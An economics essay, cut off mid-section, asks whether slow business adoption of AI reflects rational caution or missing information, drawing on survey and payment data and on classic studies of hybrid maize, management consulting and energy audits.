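# Slow AI adoption: rational caution or information failure?

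## What does it mean to call AI adoption slow?

AI adoption means that firms and workers start using artificial intelligence in their ordinary work. It drew wide attention after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, which made generative AI (software that produces text, code or images on request) available to anyone with a browser. Many studies since then report that people who use such tools get more done on average. Yet in the autumn of 2026, only about one American business in four told the Census Bureau that it had used AI in any part of its operations during the previous two weeks. The rest may have judged correctly that AI would not be profitable for them, they may lack some fact that would change their minds, or they may know that it would be profitable but be held back by something else. Forecasts of how fast AI will spread depend on which explanation is right, because firms can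 get missing information quickly, but a tool that suits a job poorly will continue to do so until the tool or the job changes.

*Adoption* here means any use of a technology in real work, as counted by a survey or a payment record. A dental practice whose receptionist had a chatbot reword one email last week can count as an adopter, and so can a bank that uses AI in every department. The two differ in *depth of use*, meaning how many of an adopter's tasks, hours or business functions involve the technology.

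*Rational caution* means declining or delaying adoption on beliefs that fit the available evidence and the user's own costs and risks. Picture a two-person accounting practice that tries an AI system on tax returns, finds that checking each return takes as long as preparing it, and gives the thing up. *Information failure* is non-adoption that would end if the user had accurate information, either because the user's beliefs are wrong or because nobody can get the facts at a reasonable cost. A roofer who thinks that quoting software costs $500 a month, when it costs $30 and would free every Sunday evening, is a case of it. *Other obstacles* are reasons that remain when beliefs are right and adoption would pay. The claims manager at an insurer may know perfectly well that an AI system would halve the paperwork, and block it anyway because the manager's pay depends on the size of the team. (Caution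 and information failure can overlap, since a firm may wait quite sensibly for facts that nobody has gathered yet.)

Before sorting non-adopters into these groups it would help to know how many there are. The published figures differ by a factor of four.

### Why the measures disagree

*Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026), a Federal Reserve note, compares three surveys' estimates for the end of 2025. The Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey (BTOS), which samples 1.2 million businesses, found that about 18% of firms used AI. The Real-Time Population Survey, an online survey of working-age adults, found that about 41% of workers used generative AI for their jobs. The Atlanta Fed's Survey of Business Uncertainty, which goes to senior executives, found that 78% of the labour force worked at firms that used AI of any kind, and about 54% at firms that used large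 language models, the technology behind chatbots.

Part of the gap comes only from differences in what is counted. In a hypothetical economy of 100 firms, 95 have 10 employees each and five have 610 each, for a total of 4,000 workers. This is close to the American pattern, where, by Allen's figures, firms with fewer than 50 employees make up 95% of all firms and 27% of employment. We can compare two cases in which 18 of the 100 firms adopt AI.

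| | Small adopters (of 95) | Large adopters (of 5) | Share of firms | Share of employees at adopting firms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version A | 16 | 2 | 18% | 34.5% |
| Version B | 13 | 5 | 18% | 79.5% |

A survey that counts every firm equally would show the same adoption rate in both versions. A survey that weights firms by their number of employees would show a rate more than twice as high in version B as in version A. If half the staff at adopting firms use AI themselves, a survey of workers would find 17% using it in version A and 40% in version B.

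Version B reproduces Allen's three numbers almost exactly, but the Census data look like version A. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) used a special supplement to the BTOS from the same winter and found that 18% of firms used AI, or 32% when weighted by employment. Weighting closes 14 of the 60 points between the Census figure and the Atlanta Fed's. The remaining 46 points reflect a disagreement about the facts, or at least different answers from firms, and much of it must concern large firms. Adoption in the Atlanta survey is highest in the largest size class, so the rate there must be at least the 78% average, while most large firms that answer the Census Bureau do not report using AI.

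Allen offers several possible reasons. The BTOS began with a deliberately conservative question, and its respondents may still think only substantial use counts. The person who fills in the form may not know what colleagues do (10 to 11% of respondents tick "do not know"). Senior executives may feel some pressure to claim their firms use AI. Bonney and colleagues report that only about 10% of the businesses approached answered the Census supplement, though it is hard to say in which direction this would bias the result.

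In the survey of workers, 41% use generative AI on the job, but only 32% of employees work at firms that report using AI, so some people are presumably using it at firms that answered no. The comparison is rough because the BTOS covers only non-farm businesses with employees, but Bonney and colleagues found the same pattern within the Census data. Workers used AI for their tasks in 23% of firms, and some of these firms had not formally adopted it. Only 18% of firms reported using AI in a business function. The Census figure therefore looks like a low estimate of use. Allen treats the Atlanta figure as an upper bound on how many workers have access to AI tools, which seems right.

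### The Census series and its broken question

The BTOS is still the best record of change among firms, because the Census Bureau has asked businesses the question every two weeks for most of the period since September 2023. The share of businesses using AI started at 3.7%, according to Tabarrok's *AI and Employment* (2026). Goldschlag, of the Economic Innovation Group, a think tank, reports that it rose from 4.6% at the beginning of 2024 to 10% in September 2025. The share then jumped to 17.3% in November 2025.

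Nearly all of the jump came from a new question. The bureau had asked whether a business used AI "in producing goods or services", but from November it asked about use "in any of its business functions". The bureau changed the question because of interviews with respondents, and Ramp's *The Census Bureau was undercounting business AI adoption* reproduces some of what the bureau learned from them. Some respondents did not think of their business as producing goods or services, so they concluded that the question did not apply to them. Others first answered no, then mentioned that they used AI in hiring, accounting, project management or research, or that software they already had included it.

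Going by the September and November figures, about two in five of the firms that count as AI users under the new question would have answered no to the old one. Allen calculates that the new wording raised the rate in manufacturing by 159%, which makes sense because a factory can use AI in its sales office without using it in production. So some firms that seemed to have turned AI down were using it in ways the old question didn't cover. But the change in wording also means that there is no continuous data series from the 3.7% figure to the present. A Census economist who had worked on the survey opposed the change for that reason.

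Under the new wording, the national rate rose from 17.3% in mid-November 2025 to 24.6% in early October 2026, according to *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a running table of the Census releases kept by the consultancy Kent Applied. Growth sped up, from 2.2 points in the 24 weeks to May 3 to 5.1 points in the next 22 weeks.

The wording changed again on October 19. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, noticed that an executive order had led the bureau to ask whether a business used "Super Intelligence or SI", with a note that this was formerly called artificial intelligence. The first two results were 24.2% and 25.0%, the second for the two weeks to November 1. The new phrase does not seem to have changed respondents' answers much.

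Adoption rates differ widely by firm size. In late 2023 the rate was between 3% and 5% in every size class, and by September 2025, still measured with the old question, the range had widened to 7% to 13%. In Willison's averages over the six surveys to early October 2026, the rate was 40.7% for firms with 250 or more employees, 33.5% for those with 100 to 249, and 27.9% for those with 50 to 99. Rates differ less among smaller firms and rise slightly for the smallest: 23.8% for 20 to 49 employees, 22.1% for 10 to 19, 21.1% for 5 to 9, and 23.3% for one to four.

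Very small firms strongly affect the headline adoption rate because 57% of American firms have fewer than five employees. The Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reported no significant change in AI use among firms with fewer than 20 employees between December 2025 and May 2026, and put use in the smallest class below 20%. Most of the rise in that class has come since then.

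### What firms pay for

Payment records don't depend on how a respondent understands a question. Ramp, which provides businesses with corporate cards and spending software, counts a customer as an adopter if it paid for an AI product or service during the month. By that measure, 46.6% of its customers were adopters in December 2025. *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026) reports that the share had reached 56.8% by October 2026.

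Kharazian, Ramp's lead economist, had argued for most of a year that the Census Bureau was undercounting. He was right about the old question. But the new question left a gap of nearly 30 points, which was no smaller in October 2026, so something other than wording must explain it. The most likely explanation is Ramp's clientele. Businesses that sign up for a spending platform are not a random sample of all firms, which typically have fewer than five employees. Ramp also covers a whole month, while the Census Bureau asks about two weeks, and Benaich (2026) points out in *AI adoption in 2026* that a payment does not show that anybody used what the firm bought. Other errors lower Ramp's figure. According to FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026), the Ramp index leaves out free tools and AI features built into other software, among other things.

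The Ramp data are more useful for showing how much firms spend. In October 2026 the median firm spent $16.32 per employee on AI, less than the price of an ordinary chatbot subscription. Firms in the top 10% spent $801 per employee and firms in the top 1% spent $10,200. A count of adopters treats all these firms the same. Kharazian estimates that 1% of businesses supply 80% of the revenue going to OpenAI and Anthropic, and that most of those businesses are venture-backed companies in technology, finance and technical services. Engineering teams accounted for 72% of the spending that Ramp could assign to a department.

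### How deep the use goes

The Census supplement also shows limited use among adopters. Of the firms that use AI, 57% use it in three or fewer of the 15 business functions on the bureau's list. Sales and marketing is the most common, at 52% of adopters, followed by strategy and business development at 45% and IT at 41%. Among firms whose workers use generative AI for their own tasks, 65% use it for three tasks or fewer, and writing or editing is by far the most common task. Two thirds of users rely on AI only to help with tasks that people still do.

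The 57% may be a poor measure of shallow use because it includes very small firms, which are the majority. A firm with four employees hardly has 15 functions to put AI into, and three may be most of what it does in an office. The figure would measure shallow use better if it covered only firms large enough to have separate departments.

Surveys of workers avoid that problem and also find a lot of light use. By Allen's figures, 41% of workers used generative AI for their jobs in November 2025, but only 12% had used it every day of the previous week. In the second quarter of 2026, the latest in the data behind the FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?*, 39.2% of employed adults had used generative AI for work in the past week, and it assisted 6.3% of all work hours. Dividing the second figure by the first, we find that people who used it that week had its help for roughly a sixth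 of their work hours, which is not trivial. Workers estimated that it saved 2.2% of all work hours.

The share of work hours assisted by AI has risen from 4.1% to 6.3% since late 2024, and most of that growth appears to have come from new users. *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026), by the team that runs the underlying survey, found that average weekly hours of use among people who use AI for work stayed flat from November 2024 to May 2026. The FRED Blog instead interprets the rise as a sign that existing users are relying on the tools more heavily. Executives don't seem to use AI more heavily than their staff. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia and found that more than two thirds used AI regularly, for an average of an hour and a half a week.

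There is also little sign yet that businesses leave AI to work by itself. Stevens (2026), in *No sign of autonomous AI in spending data*, reasoned that the activity of software agents working around the clock would not follow the office calendar. In Ramp's data, businesses' AI use holds steady from Monday to Friday and drops sharply at the weekend, as their card spending does.

Bick and colleagues call generative AI adoption "widespread but shallow". They asked workers which of the ten most important tasks in their occupation they performed, and for which of those they regularly used generative AI. In four out of five occupations, more than 20% of workers use it. The task with the highest use is reading documents to gather technical information, at 61%, so nearly four in ten people who do that task don't regularly use AI for it. Non-use is therefore hard to explain by the nature of the work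 alone, since people doing the same task, presumably with much the same tools available, make different choices.

### Compared with computers and the internet

IBM launched its personal computer in 1981. Three years later, 24.6% of employed adults used a computer at work, and the share did not reach 49.8% until 1997, according to Census figures collected by Goldschlag. Generative AI had reached 33.3% of workers within two years of ChatGPT's launch and 45.2% after three and a half years, according to Bick, Blandin and Deming's *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate for Work* (2026). Its share rose 12 points in 21 months, while the share for computers rose about 2 points a year. The 1984 figure also overstates PC use because it includes computers of every kind.

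In *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI*, Bick, Blandin and Deming measure adoption from the launch of each technology's first mass-market product. Their data, which run to late 2024, show generative AI spreading at work about as fast as the PC had. Its overall use, including at home, was higher than that of the PC or the internet at the same point after launch.

These comparisons somewhat favor AI. Using a PC meant buying one, and going online meant paying for a connection. A chatbot runs on equipment that most office workers already have, and the basic version is often free. Trying one is a much smaller decision, and that alone should make the first-use figures climb faster.

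No data series on firms' use of PCs or the internet is closely comparable to the BTOS. AI reached a quarter of all firms within four years of ChatGPT's release, which is much faster than Goldschlag's industrial examples. Electricity went from 9% of manufacturing horsepower in 1909 to 53% in 1929, and sixty years after the first industrial robot, only 12% of American manufacturing establishments used robots. But the starting date for AI is debatable. For most of the time the Census question has been asked, its examples included machine learning and voice recognition, which are older than ChatGPT. *AI Adoption in America* (McElheran, Li and colleagues, 2023) used a 2018 survey and found that fewer than 6% of firms used AI, or just over 18% weighted by employment. Measured from that survey, AI took eight years to reach a quarter of firms, which is less striking.

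"Slow" is the wrong word for the share of workers who use generative AI at all, which has grown faster than computer use did. It is a fair description of the level of adoption among firms, particularly large ones. One would expect somebody in a staff of 250 to have found a use for AI, yet most large firms still do not report any. The word is less fair to the pace of adoption among firms, which more than doubled during 2026. It fits depth of use best. Hours per working user did not grow in a year and a half during which the tools improved a great deal, and spending at the median firm remains tiny. People who use AI a little count as adopters in every headline figure, so an explanation of slow adoption has to cover them as well as the firms that report no use.

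## Why would anyone sensibly decline a technology that pays on average?

A firm can believe every study that finds gains from AI and still be right not to adopt it, because the studies mostly report averages and the firm has to weigh its own benefit and costs. Economists write the decision as a rule: user *i* adopts if *B*ᵢ > *C*ᵢ, where *B*ᵢ is the benefit to that user, or gross return, and *C*ᵢ is everything the user has to spend to get it. For an AI system, that includes the subscription and the hours staff spend setting it up and checking its work. The net return is *B*ᵢ − *C*ᵢ.

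Suppose 100 firms are considering an AI system that would cost each of them $15,000 a year. It would be worth $50,000 a year to 40 of them, perhaps because they handle a lot of routine correspondence, and $5,000 to the other 60. The average benefit is $23,000, for a net gain of $8,000, so a salesman could truthfully tell all 100 firms that the system pays on average. But 40 firms would gain $35,000 each and 60 would lose $10,000 each. The group would gain $1.4 million a year if only the 40 adopted, and persuading the rest to adopt would reduce that to $800,000. The best adoption rate for these firms is therefore 40%.

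Firms like these have *heterogeneous returns*. A study of the 40 users would find a net gain of $35,000, and a trial that gave the system to randomly chosen firms would find about $8,000. None of the 60 could tell from either figure what would happen to it.

The average benefit does not determine how many firms should adopt. Suppose instead that benefits range evenly from zero to $46,000. The average benefit is still $23,000 and the cost is still $15,000, but now about 67 of the 100 firms gain by adopting. A firm with a benefit of exactly $15,000 is the *marginal adopter*, for which adopting and declining are equally good. Firms near that point respond to small changes. If the cost fell by $1,000, about two more would adopt. In the first version, no firm is near the margin, so a $9,000 cut in the cost would add no adopters, while an $11,000 cut would add all 60 firms that had declined.

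So far every firm has known its own benefit. A firm that cannot tell which group it belongs to faces a gamble, with a 40% chance of gaining $35,000 and a 60% chance of losing $10,000. The expected gain is $8,000, but an owner who dislikes risk will value the gamble at less than that. Economists put a number on this with the *certainty equivalent*, the sure sum that the owner would like just as much as the gamble. A common approximation is

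certainty equivalent = mean − (*a*/2) × variance

where *a* measures how much the owner dislikes risk. In thousands of dollars the mean is 8 and the variance is 486 (0.4 × 0.6 × 45²). An owner with *a* = 0.02 values the gamble at about $3,100 and adopts. One with *a* = 0.05, perhaps because the business has little cash in reserve, values it at about minus $4,150 and declines. They have the same beliefs, and the beliefs are correct. The second owner is being rationally cautious, though better information could still change the decision if somebody could find out cheaply which group the firm was in.

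### Hybrid corn

The classic evidence on uneven returns comes from farming. Hybrid corn seed, which breeders make by crossing selected lines of maize, yields more than ordinary seed. But farmers have to buy it again every season, because seed saved from the harvest loses most of this advantage. In *Hybrid Corn*, Griliches (1957) asked why some parts of the United States adopted the seed years before others.

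His method was to fit an S-shaped logistic curve to the use of hybrid seed in each state and crop district:

share using hybrid = *K* / (1 + e^−(*a* + *bt*))

Here *t* is time, and *a* is a constant, unrelated to the *a* for risk, that sets how early the curve begins to rise. The curve reduces each area's history to an origin (when adoption started), a slope (how fast it spread, set by *b*) and a ceiling (*K*, where it levelled off). Much of the difference in origins came from the supply side. Breeders took longer to develop hybrids suited to some areas, and seed producers took longer to start selling there, so a farmer in a late district may have had nothing worth buying. Griliches (1960) concluded in the subtitle of *Hybrid corn and the economics of innovation* that differences in profitability explain the geographic differences in use.

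The curve describes adoption more than it explains it. Griliches later wrote that he was not entirely happy with it, since it has adoption rising simply because time passes. In an appendix to his thesis, he had tried a model in which the rate of adoption depended directly on profitability.

Low adoption can mean a late start, a slow climb or a low ceiling, and early figures don't separate these very well. Imagine two districts whose adoption starts out growing at the same rate (*b* = 0.5 a year), one heading for 100% and the other for 40%. After six years, the first could be at 12% and the second at 10%. Four years later, they would be at 50% and 29%. If returns differ among potential adopters, a ceiling well below 100% may be sensible.

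### The Kenyan maize puzzle

American farmers eventually used hybrid seed almost everywhere, but Kenyan farmers did not, even though the first popular hybrid in western Kenya had spread at least as fast as hybrids had in the American corn belt. In *Selection and Comparative Advantage in Technology Adoption*, Suri (2009) tried to explain why. Trials at Kenyan experiment stations had found that hybrid seed and fertiliser raised maize yields by 40% to 100%, and both had been available since the 1960s. Yet among about 1,200 households in maize-growing areas, 66% planted hybrid seed in 1997 and 60% in 2004.

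The figures come from a panel survey by Kenya's Tegemeo Institute and Michigan State University that followed the same households from 1996 to 2004. Total adoption barely changed, but 30% of households switched into or out of hybrid seed at least once over the 1997, 2000 and 2004 rounds. Half planted it in every round, and 20% never did.

How much would hybrid seed have raised yields? The standard methods give wildly different answers on the same data.

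| Comparison | Estimated gain in yield | Whose gain it mostly reflects |
|---|---|---|
| Households with hybrid against households without | 50% to 100% | Everyone's, mixed up with other differences between the farmers |
| The same household in years with and without hybrid | 0% to 9% | Households that switch |
| Households near a fertiliser shop against those far away | 150% to over 200% | Households whose choice depends on distance |

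If every farmer had the same return, the second and third rows should agree. Suri argues that they differ because they measure returns for different farmers. The second row reflects only households that switch, because those that always or never plant hybrid don't affect the comparison. The third row is an instrumental-variable estimate. It uses distance from a shop in place of a lottery, assuming that distance affects yields only by making hybrid harder to get. It reflects the return for farmers whose decision to plant hybrid depends on that distance.

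### How the switchers reveal everyone else's returns

Suri's own method gives each farmer two traits. General skill, τ, raises yields by the same proportion whichever seed the farmer plants. Comparative advantage, θ, matters more with one seed than with the other. Leaving out weather and other inputs, the logarithm of farmer *i*'s yield is

- with ordinary seed: α + θᵢ + τᵢ
- with hybrid seed: α + β + (1 + φ)θᵢ + τᵢ

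A farmer's return to hybrid seed is the difference between the two lines, β + φθᵢ, where β is the average return. If φ is negative, farmers who do well with ordinary seed gain less from switching.

Nobody can observe what a farmer would have harvested with the other seed in the same season. Farmers who switch provide the closest comparison, because they use both kinds in different years. As a simplified example with invented numbers, suppose that farmers who gave up hybrid between 1997 and 2004 harvest 10 bags an acre with ordinary seed and gained 10% when they used hybrid. Those who took it up harvest 12 bags with ordinary seed and gain nothing from hybrid. A straight line through these two points implies that each bag less with ordinary seed corresponds to five percentage points more from hybrid. Extending the line to farmers who never plant hybrid, and who harvest five bags, gives an estimated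 return of 35%, although they were never observed using it. The same line gives an estimated return for farmers who always plant hybrid.

The real calculation controls for rainfall, labour and other inputs, and Suri's preferred version also uses each household's fertiliser history. That version gives a mean gross return of about 60%. Some farmers have returns as high as 150%, but many have returns near or below zero.

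Those percentages are really differences in logarithms, which Suri reads as percentages, an approximation that works only for small numbers. A difference of 0.60 is a rise of about 82%, and a difference of 1.5 means that yields more than quadruple. The 60% also leaves out two of the 22 districts, where many adults died during the period, probably in large part from HIV. When she includes them, the same model puts the average at 9%, or at 92% if it also allows the effects of other inputs to differ with hybrid seed, so I would not put much weight on the exact mean.

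These figures come from the 2009 working paper. Suri (2011) published the study in *Econometrica* under the same title. The abstract describes the same groups of farmers and states the same conclusion, word for word, but doesn't include the figures.

### Who declined, and why

Households that planted hybrid seed in every round had solid positive returns, while the switchers' returns were about zero. Suri argues that these marginal adopters changed seed when supplies ran short or prices moved. In 2000, for instance, no household in the sample used one common fertiliser because the country had none. A farmer who gains little either way has little reason to look for a substitute.

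Oddly, the households that never planted hybrid had the highest estimated yield returns to it, around 150%. In a World Bank blog post recommending the method, Michler and Tjernström summarise the study by saying that farmers with a comparative advantage in hybrid tended to adopt it. That is at best true of net returns, not of gains in yield.

Suri argues that some farmers declined hybrid seed because it was too costly to obtain. In 1997, farmers who did not use hybrid seed lived about 9 km from the nearest fertiliser seller, compared with about 5 km for those who did. Hybrid seed had one fixed price across the country, so dealers could not charge more in remote villages and had no reason to open there. The households with the highest estimated returns also tended to live further from a usable road. For them, *C*ᵢ in the adoption rule exceeded even a large *B*ᵢ.

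This is plausible, but she does not give the cost of access in shillings. She shows that estimated returns rise with distance and infers that the net return must be low. A 9 km journey is a burden for a farmer carrying fertiliser, but it would have to be very expensive to cancel out the gain from a fourfold harvest.

She also considers other explanations. If farmers were still learning about hybrid maize, adoption should have been rising, but it was flat. Only about 0.3% of those using traditional seed said they were experimenting. Lack of credit also seems a poor explanation. In 2004, 41% of households tried to borrow and 83% of those succeeded, with no significant difference between the groups. She admits, though, that people who expect a refusal may not ask. Hybrid and ordinary maize sell at the same price, and farmers were equally likely to cite taste as a reason for choosing either.

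Her model leaves out risk, which can count against an old technology as well as a new one. Including it might well make non-adoption harder to explain, because harvests varied less among hybrid growers than among other farmers. She suggests that some farmers plant hybrid partly as insurance, even where it adds little to the average harvest.

The rival account I find hardest to dismiss comes from experiments by Duflo, Kremer and Robinson, which Suri describes. They offered farmers in western Kenya a way to commit to buying fertiliser just after the harvest, when they had money, instead of at planting time. This raised fertiliser use by 17%, about as much as halving the price would have. Some farmers apparently knew that fertiliser paid and wanted to buy it, but had spent their money by planting time. Under the definitions used here, that is an "other obstacle", and in Suri's model it would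 count as a high cost.

### An objection to the method

In the example with the bags, the estimate for farmers who never plant hybrid depends on why they harvest so little. The method attributes their poor harvests with ordinary seed to low θ, which implies a high return to hybrid. But they might instead be worse off in every respect, with poor land or less skill, so that τ is low. The method assumes that τ is unrelated to who adopts.

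Suzuki (2024), in *Revisiting Correlated Random Coefficient Model in Technology Adoption*, shows that this assumption fails if farmers maximise profit and hybrid seed costs more than ordinary seed. Suppose hybrid seed would raise two farmers' yields by 40%, at an extra cost to each worth three bags of maize. The more skilled farmer harvests ten bags with ordinary seed, so hybrid would add four, and he adopts it. The less skilled farmer harvests five, so hybrid would add only two, and he declines. Their percentage returns are identical, so the difference in general skill alone determines who adopts.

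More formally, the farmer compares

price × general skill × (hybrid yield − ordinary yield) with the extra cost of hybrid

where both yields are those of a farmer of average skill with the same θ. If the extra cost were zero, skill would drop out, because multiplying the bracket by a positive number cannot change whether it is above zero. With any extra cost, skill stays in. And hybrid did cost more: in 1997, farmers who used it spent almost seven times as much per acre on fertiliser as those who did not.

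Suzuki then simulated 1,000 datasets of farmers who behave this way, with known true returns, and ran the method on them. The estimates were right for the switchers but badly wrong for the farmers who always or never adopted. The errors disappeared when the simulated farmers ignored their general skill when choosing a seed, which confirms that the errors come from farmers taking that skill into account.

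A second set of simulations concerns events that farmers know about before they choose, such as a death in the family. These can affect both the choice of seed and the harvest. Earlier studies controlled for such events, but Suzuki finds that the estimates stay biased even then. Suzuki offers no fix for either problem, and adds that real farmers may not behave like those in the model.

There are signs of trouble in the original tables as well. Two rounds of data give Suri's basic model six numbers from which to work out five unknowns, and the spare one allows a test of whether the model fits. The test statistic should normally come out below about 4. In the six versions she reports, it runs from 11 to 305. This doesn't tell us which assumption is wrong, but at least one of them probably is. (She gives no such statistic for the preferred version with fertiliser, which produced the 60%.)

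So the 150% is the least reliable number in the study. If the farmers who never planted hybrid had low general skill or poor land, the method has probably overstated their return, though the error could also come from the slope of the line. A lower true return would make her conclusion more plausible, because it is much easier to see why someone would turn down a modest gain than a fourfold harvest.

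The finding about the switchers is much firmer. It compares the same households with and without hybrid, so it doesn't require extrapolating to people who never tried it. The comparison would be biased if households dropped hybrid in years when something else was also hurting the harvest, so she controls for changes in the household and for rainfall. Three in ten households switched in and out of hybrid, which supposedly raised yields by half or more, and on average they lost almost nothing when they stopped using it.

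Gains were uneven in other studies too. In field experiments by Duflo, Kremer and Robinson (2008), fertiliser used alone earned western Kenyan farmers an average return of about 70% a year, but fertiliser combined with hybrid seed earned them nothing. *Heterogeneous returns and the persistence of agricultural technology adoption* evaluates a scheme that supplied cocoa farmers in Ghana with fertiliser and other inputs on credit. Average production rose greatly, but a substantial share of the farmers probably lost money after paying for the inputs. Those with low returns were more likely to leave the scheme, as one would expect if farmers respond to their own results rather than the average.

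Sometimes the product needs to change. Bird, Carter and colleagues (2020) studied a seed company that expanded into western Kenya with maize bred for local conditions. In a three-year randomised trial, the new varieties raised yields and revenues for farmers who already used fertiliser and hybrids bred for elsewhere, and also for poorer farmers who used neither. Some of the poorer farmers had presumably been turning down seed that did not suit their land, much like farmers in Griliches's late districts.

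*Agricultural Technology in Africa* (Suri, Udry and colleagues, 2024) reviews research on why African farming has adopted so little new technology. It covers credit, insurance, knowledge, access to markets, labour and land, and concludes that no single constraint can explain the low adoption. It particularly emphasises differences between farms. Whether a seed or fertiliser pays depends on soil, rainfall, altitude, roads and local prices, so what works on one farm may lose money on another. This makes good products harder to develop and to choose, since each one suits fewer buyers.

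### Does the argument carry over to AI?

The adoption rule applies to AI at least as well as it does to maize, and in one way better, because a firm can use AI for some tasks and not others and so apply the rule to each task separately. Kenyan farmers made something close to an all-or-nothing choice, with only 2% planting both kinds of seed in the same season. A property manager might use AI to draft letters to tenants, where a mistake is easy to spot, but not for the service-charge accounts. If AI clearly pays for a few tasks in most firms and for many tasks in only a few firms, we would expect its use to be widespread but shallow. We would expect the same if most firms had never looked beyond the first few tasks, so the pattern can't show which explanation is right.

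Some firms may be in the same position as the remote farmers. A law firm with its files in a twenty-year-old database could have more to gain from AI than most current users, and still decline it because connecting it to the database would cost too much. If the connection became cheap, the firm would have good reason to adopt AI at once.

The assumption that travels badly is that people know their own returns. Suri had good grounds for making it. About 90% of the households had planted hybrid at some point, and on average 19.4 years had passed since they first did. The seed had hardly changed, either: the most popular variety in 2004, on about 70% of plots, dated from 1986. (Even in Kenya the assumption may not hold everywhere. In the poor district that Duflo, Kremer and Robinson studied, only 35.7% of farmers had ever used hybrid seed.)

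ChatGPT has been available for four years, and the models behind it have changed many times. A firm that tried an AI system in early 2024 and gave it up as unreliable may have been right. But the maker has since replaced that product, so by late 2026 a decision to stay away could rest on a badly outdated belief. A farmer who gave up a 1986 seed in 1997 and considered trying it again in 2004 did not have this problem, because the seed was still the same.

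Programmes that teach African farmers about new technologies through training, text messages or videos have mostly had modest effects on adoption, which makes sense if the farmers already knew what they needed to know. Such programmes may have larger effects when the technology or crop is new to the farmers, and AI is new to most firms. The maize evidence therefore gives us little reason to think that better information wouldn't change AI adoption.

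Repeating Suri's study on firms wouldn't easily settle the question either. Her method needs users who stop and start for reasons unrelated to how well the product works, such as a shop running out of seed. A firm that cancels an AI subscription and comes back a year later usually returns to a better tool, so a before-and-after comparison would mix the effect of using AI with the effect of its improvement. Suri could also assume that farmers knew what hybrid seed would do for them, so she didn't have to ask. With AI, researchers have to measure what firms expect and compare it with what happens, since some non-users of other technologies have turned out to be wrong.

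## How have researchers shown that non-adopters were misinformed?

To show that a non-adopter was misinformed, a researcher has to establish that adopting would have benefited them and that they would have adopted had they known this. A low adoption rate establishes neither. Economists have mostly tested for misinformation by changing what people know about a technology, or what it costs them to try it, and then observing what they do. Where they could not run an experiment, they have looked at how much a technology benefited the users who almost didn't adopt it.

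### Free advice

Bloom, Eifert and colleagues (2013), in *Does Management Matter?*, ran a generous version of such a test. They sent free management consultants into randomly chosen plants of large Indian textile firms and compared those plants with a control group. The sample was only 17 firms around Mumbai, according to J-PAL's *Increasing Firm Productivity through Management Consulting Services in India*, a summary from a research centre that specialises in randomised trials. The consultants recommended practices such as recording quality defects, keeping track of inventory and holding a daily factory meeting. Adopting them raised productivity by 17% in the first year, and within three years the firms had opened more plants. (Bloom and colleagues' working paper of 2011 had put the gain at 11%, so the exact figure is a little uncertain.)

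Innovation Growth Lab, which keeps a database of business experiments, puts the profit gain from the practices at about $325,000 a year and the market price of the consulting at around $250,000, so a firm paying full price would have recovered it in about nine months. Bloom and colleagues name lack of information as the main reason the firms hadn't adopted the practices earlier. Many firms had never heard of the rarer practices, and they apparently didn't believe the common ones would raise profits. J-PAL calls this evidence speculative, which is fair, because the experiment did not vary information separately from the rest of the consultants' help.

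The control plants are hard to explain by a lack of information. Consultants diagnosed their problems too, but Innovation Growth Lab reports that firms with only a diagnosis typically did not adopt the more complex practices. These firms may still have lacked knowledge that is harder to acquire, since knowing that a daily quality meeting exists is different from knowing how to run one. But a consultant who stays to help also supplies labour and pressure to follow through. If an owner has no time to reorganise the stockroom, the consultant can remove that obstacle without teaching the owner anything.

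Energy audits come closer to testing the effect of information alone. Since 1976, an American government programme has sent teams of engineering students and their teachers to small and medium-sized factories that ask for a visit. The team tours the plant, looks for problems such as air leaks, and writes a report listing possible projects with the cost and yearly saving of each. Six to nine months later, the team telephones to find out which projects the plant has carried out. Anderson and Newell (2004), in *Information programs for technology adoption*, analysed 38,920 energy projects the teams had recommended to 9,034 plants. The average project would cost $7,400 and save about $5,600 a year. Plants adopted 53% of them.

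The share of projects held up only by a lack of information was probably below 53%. Anderson and Newell had no comparison group of plants without an audit, and some plants would have replaced old equipment anyway. The 53% also includes projects that a manager only promised to carry out within a year of the call. Some managers already knew about a project and used the report to win over their superiors. Still, comments in the programme's database suggest that few of the projects would have gone ahead soon without the audit.

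The other 47% are more interesting, because the plants now knew about these projects and still turned them down. Together they would have cost $186 million and saved $117 million a year, which pays back in about 19 months. Anderson and Newell estimated how long a payback each plant would tolerate by taking the midpoint between the slowest project it accepted and the fastest one it rejected. The median was 1.2 years. To turn a payback time into the yearly return *r* that a plant demands on equipment lasting *T* years, they solve

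payback = 1/*r* − 1/(*r*(1 + *r*)^*T*)

With *T* = 10, a payback of 1.2 years means a return of roughly 80% a year, far above market interest rates.

The plants may have doubted the auditors' savings estimates. Earlier studies of energy programmes run by utilities had found that actual savings were typically 50% to 80% of those predicted. At 50%, the payback time on the rejected projects doubles to 3.2 years, which is still a return of nearly 30% a year over ten years. So distrust can explain only part of the refusals, and costs that the auditors left out, such as stopping a production line, would have to explain the rest. Payback time was also a surprisingly weak predictor of plants' decisions. They accepted only about 70% of projects that would pay for themselves almost at once, and about 30% of those that would take nine years.

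The reasons plants gave for rejecting projects did not explain much either. The teams recorded at least one reason for 12,147 rejected projects. Most answers fit more than one category, so Anderson and Newell could class up to 93% of the rejections as economic, up to 82% as institutional and up to 58% as financial. "Facility change", for example, could mean that the firm was about to move out of the building or that nobody wanted the disruption. For more than a quarter of the projects, the plant said it was still considering the project.

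### Overlooking one's own data

Hanna, Mullainathan and Schwartzstein (2014), in *Learning Through Noticing*, studied people who had overlooked facts that their own work had been producing for years, rather than facts that consultants or auditors bring in from outside. Seaweed farmers in the Nusa Penida district of Indonesia tie cuttings, called pods, to lines in shallow seawater and harvest them 35 to 40 days later. The farmers in the study had done this for 18 years on average, long enough for well over a hundred harvests. They had already adopted seaweed, so the question was whether they were missing a better way to grow it.

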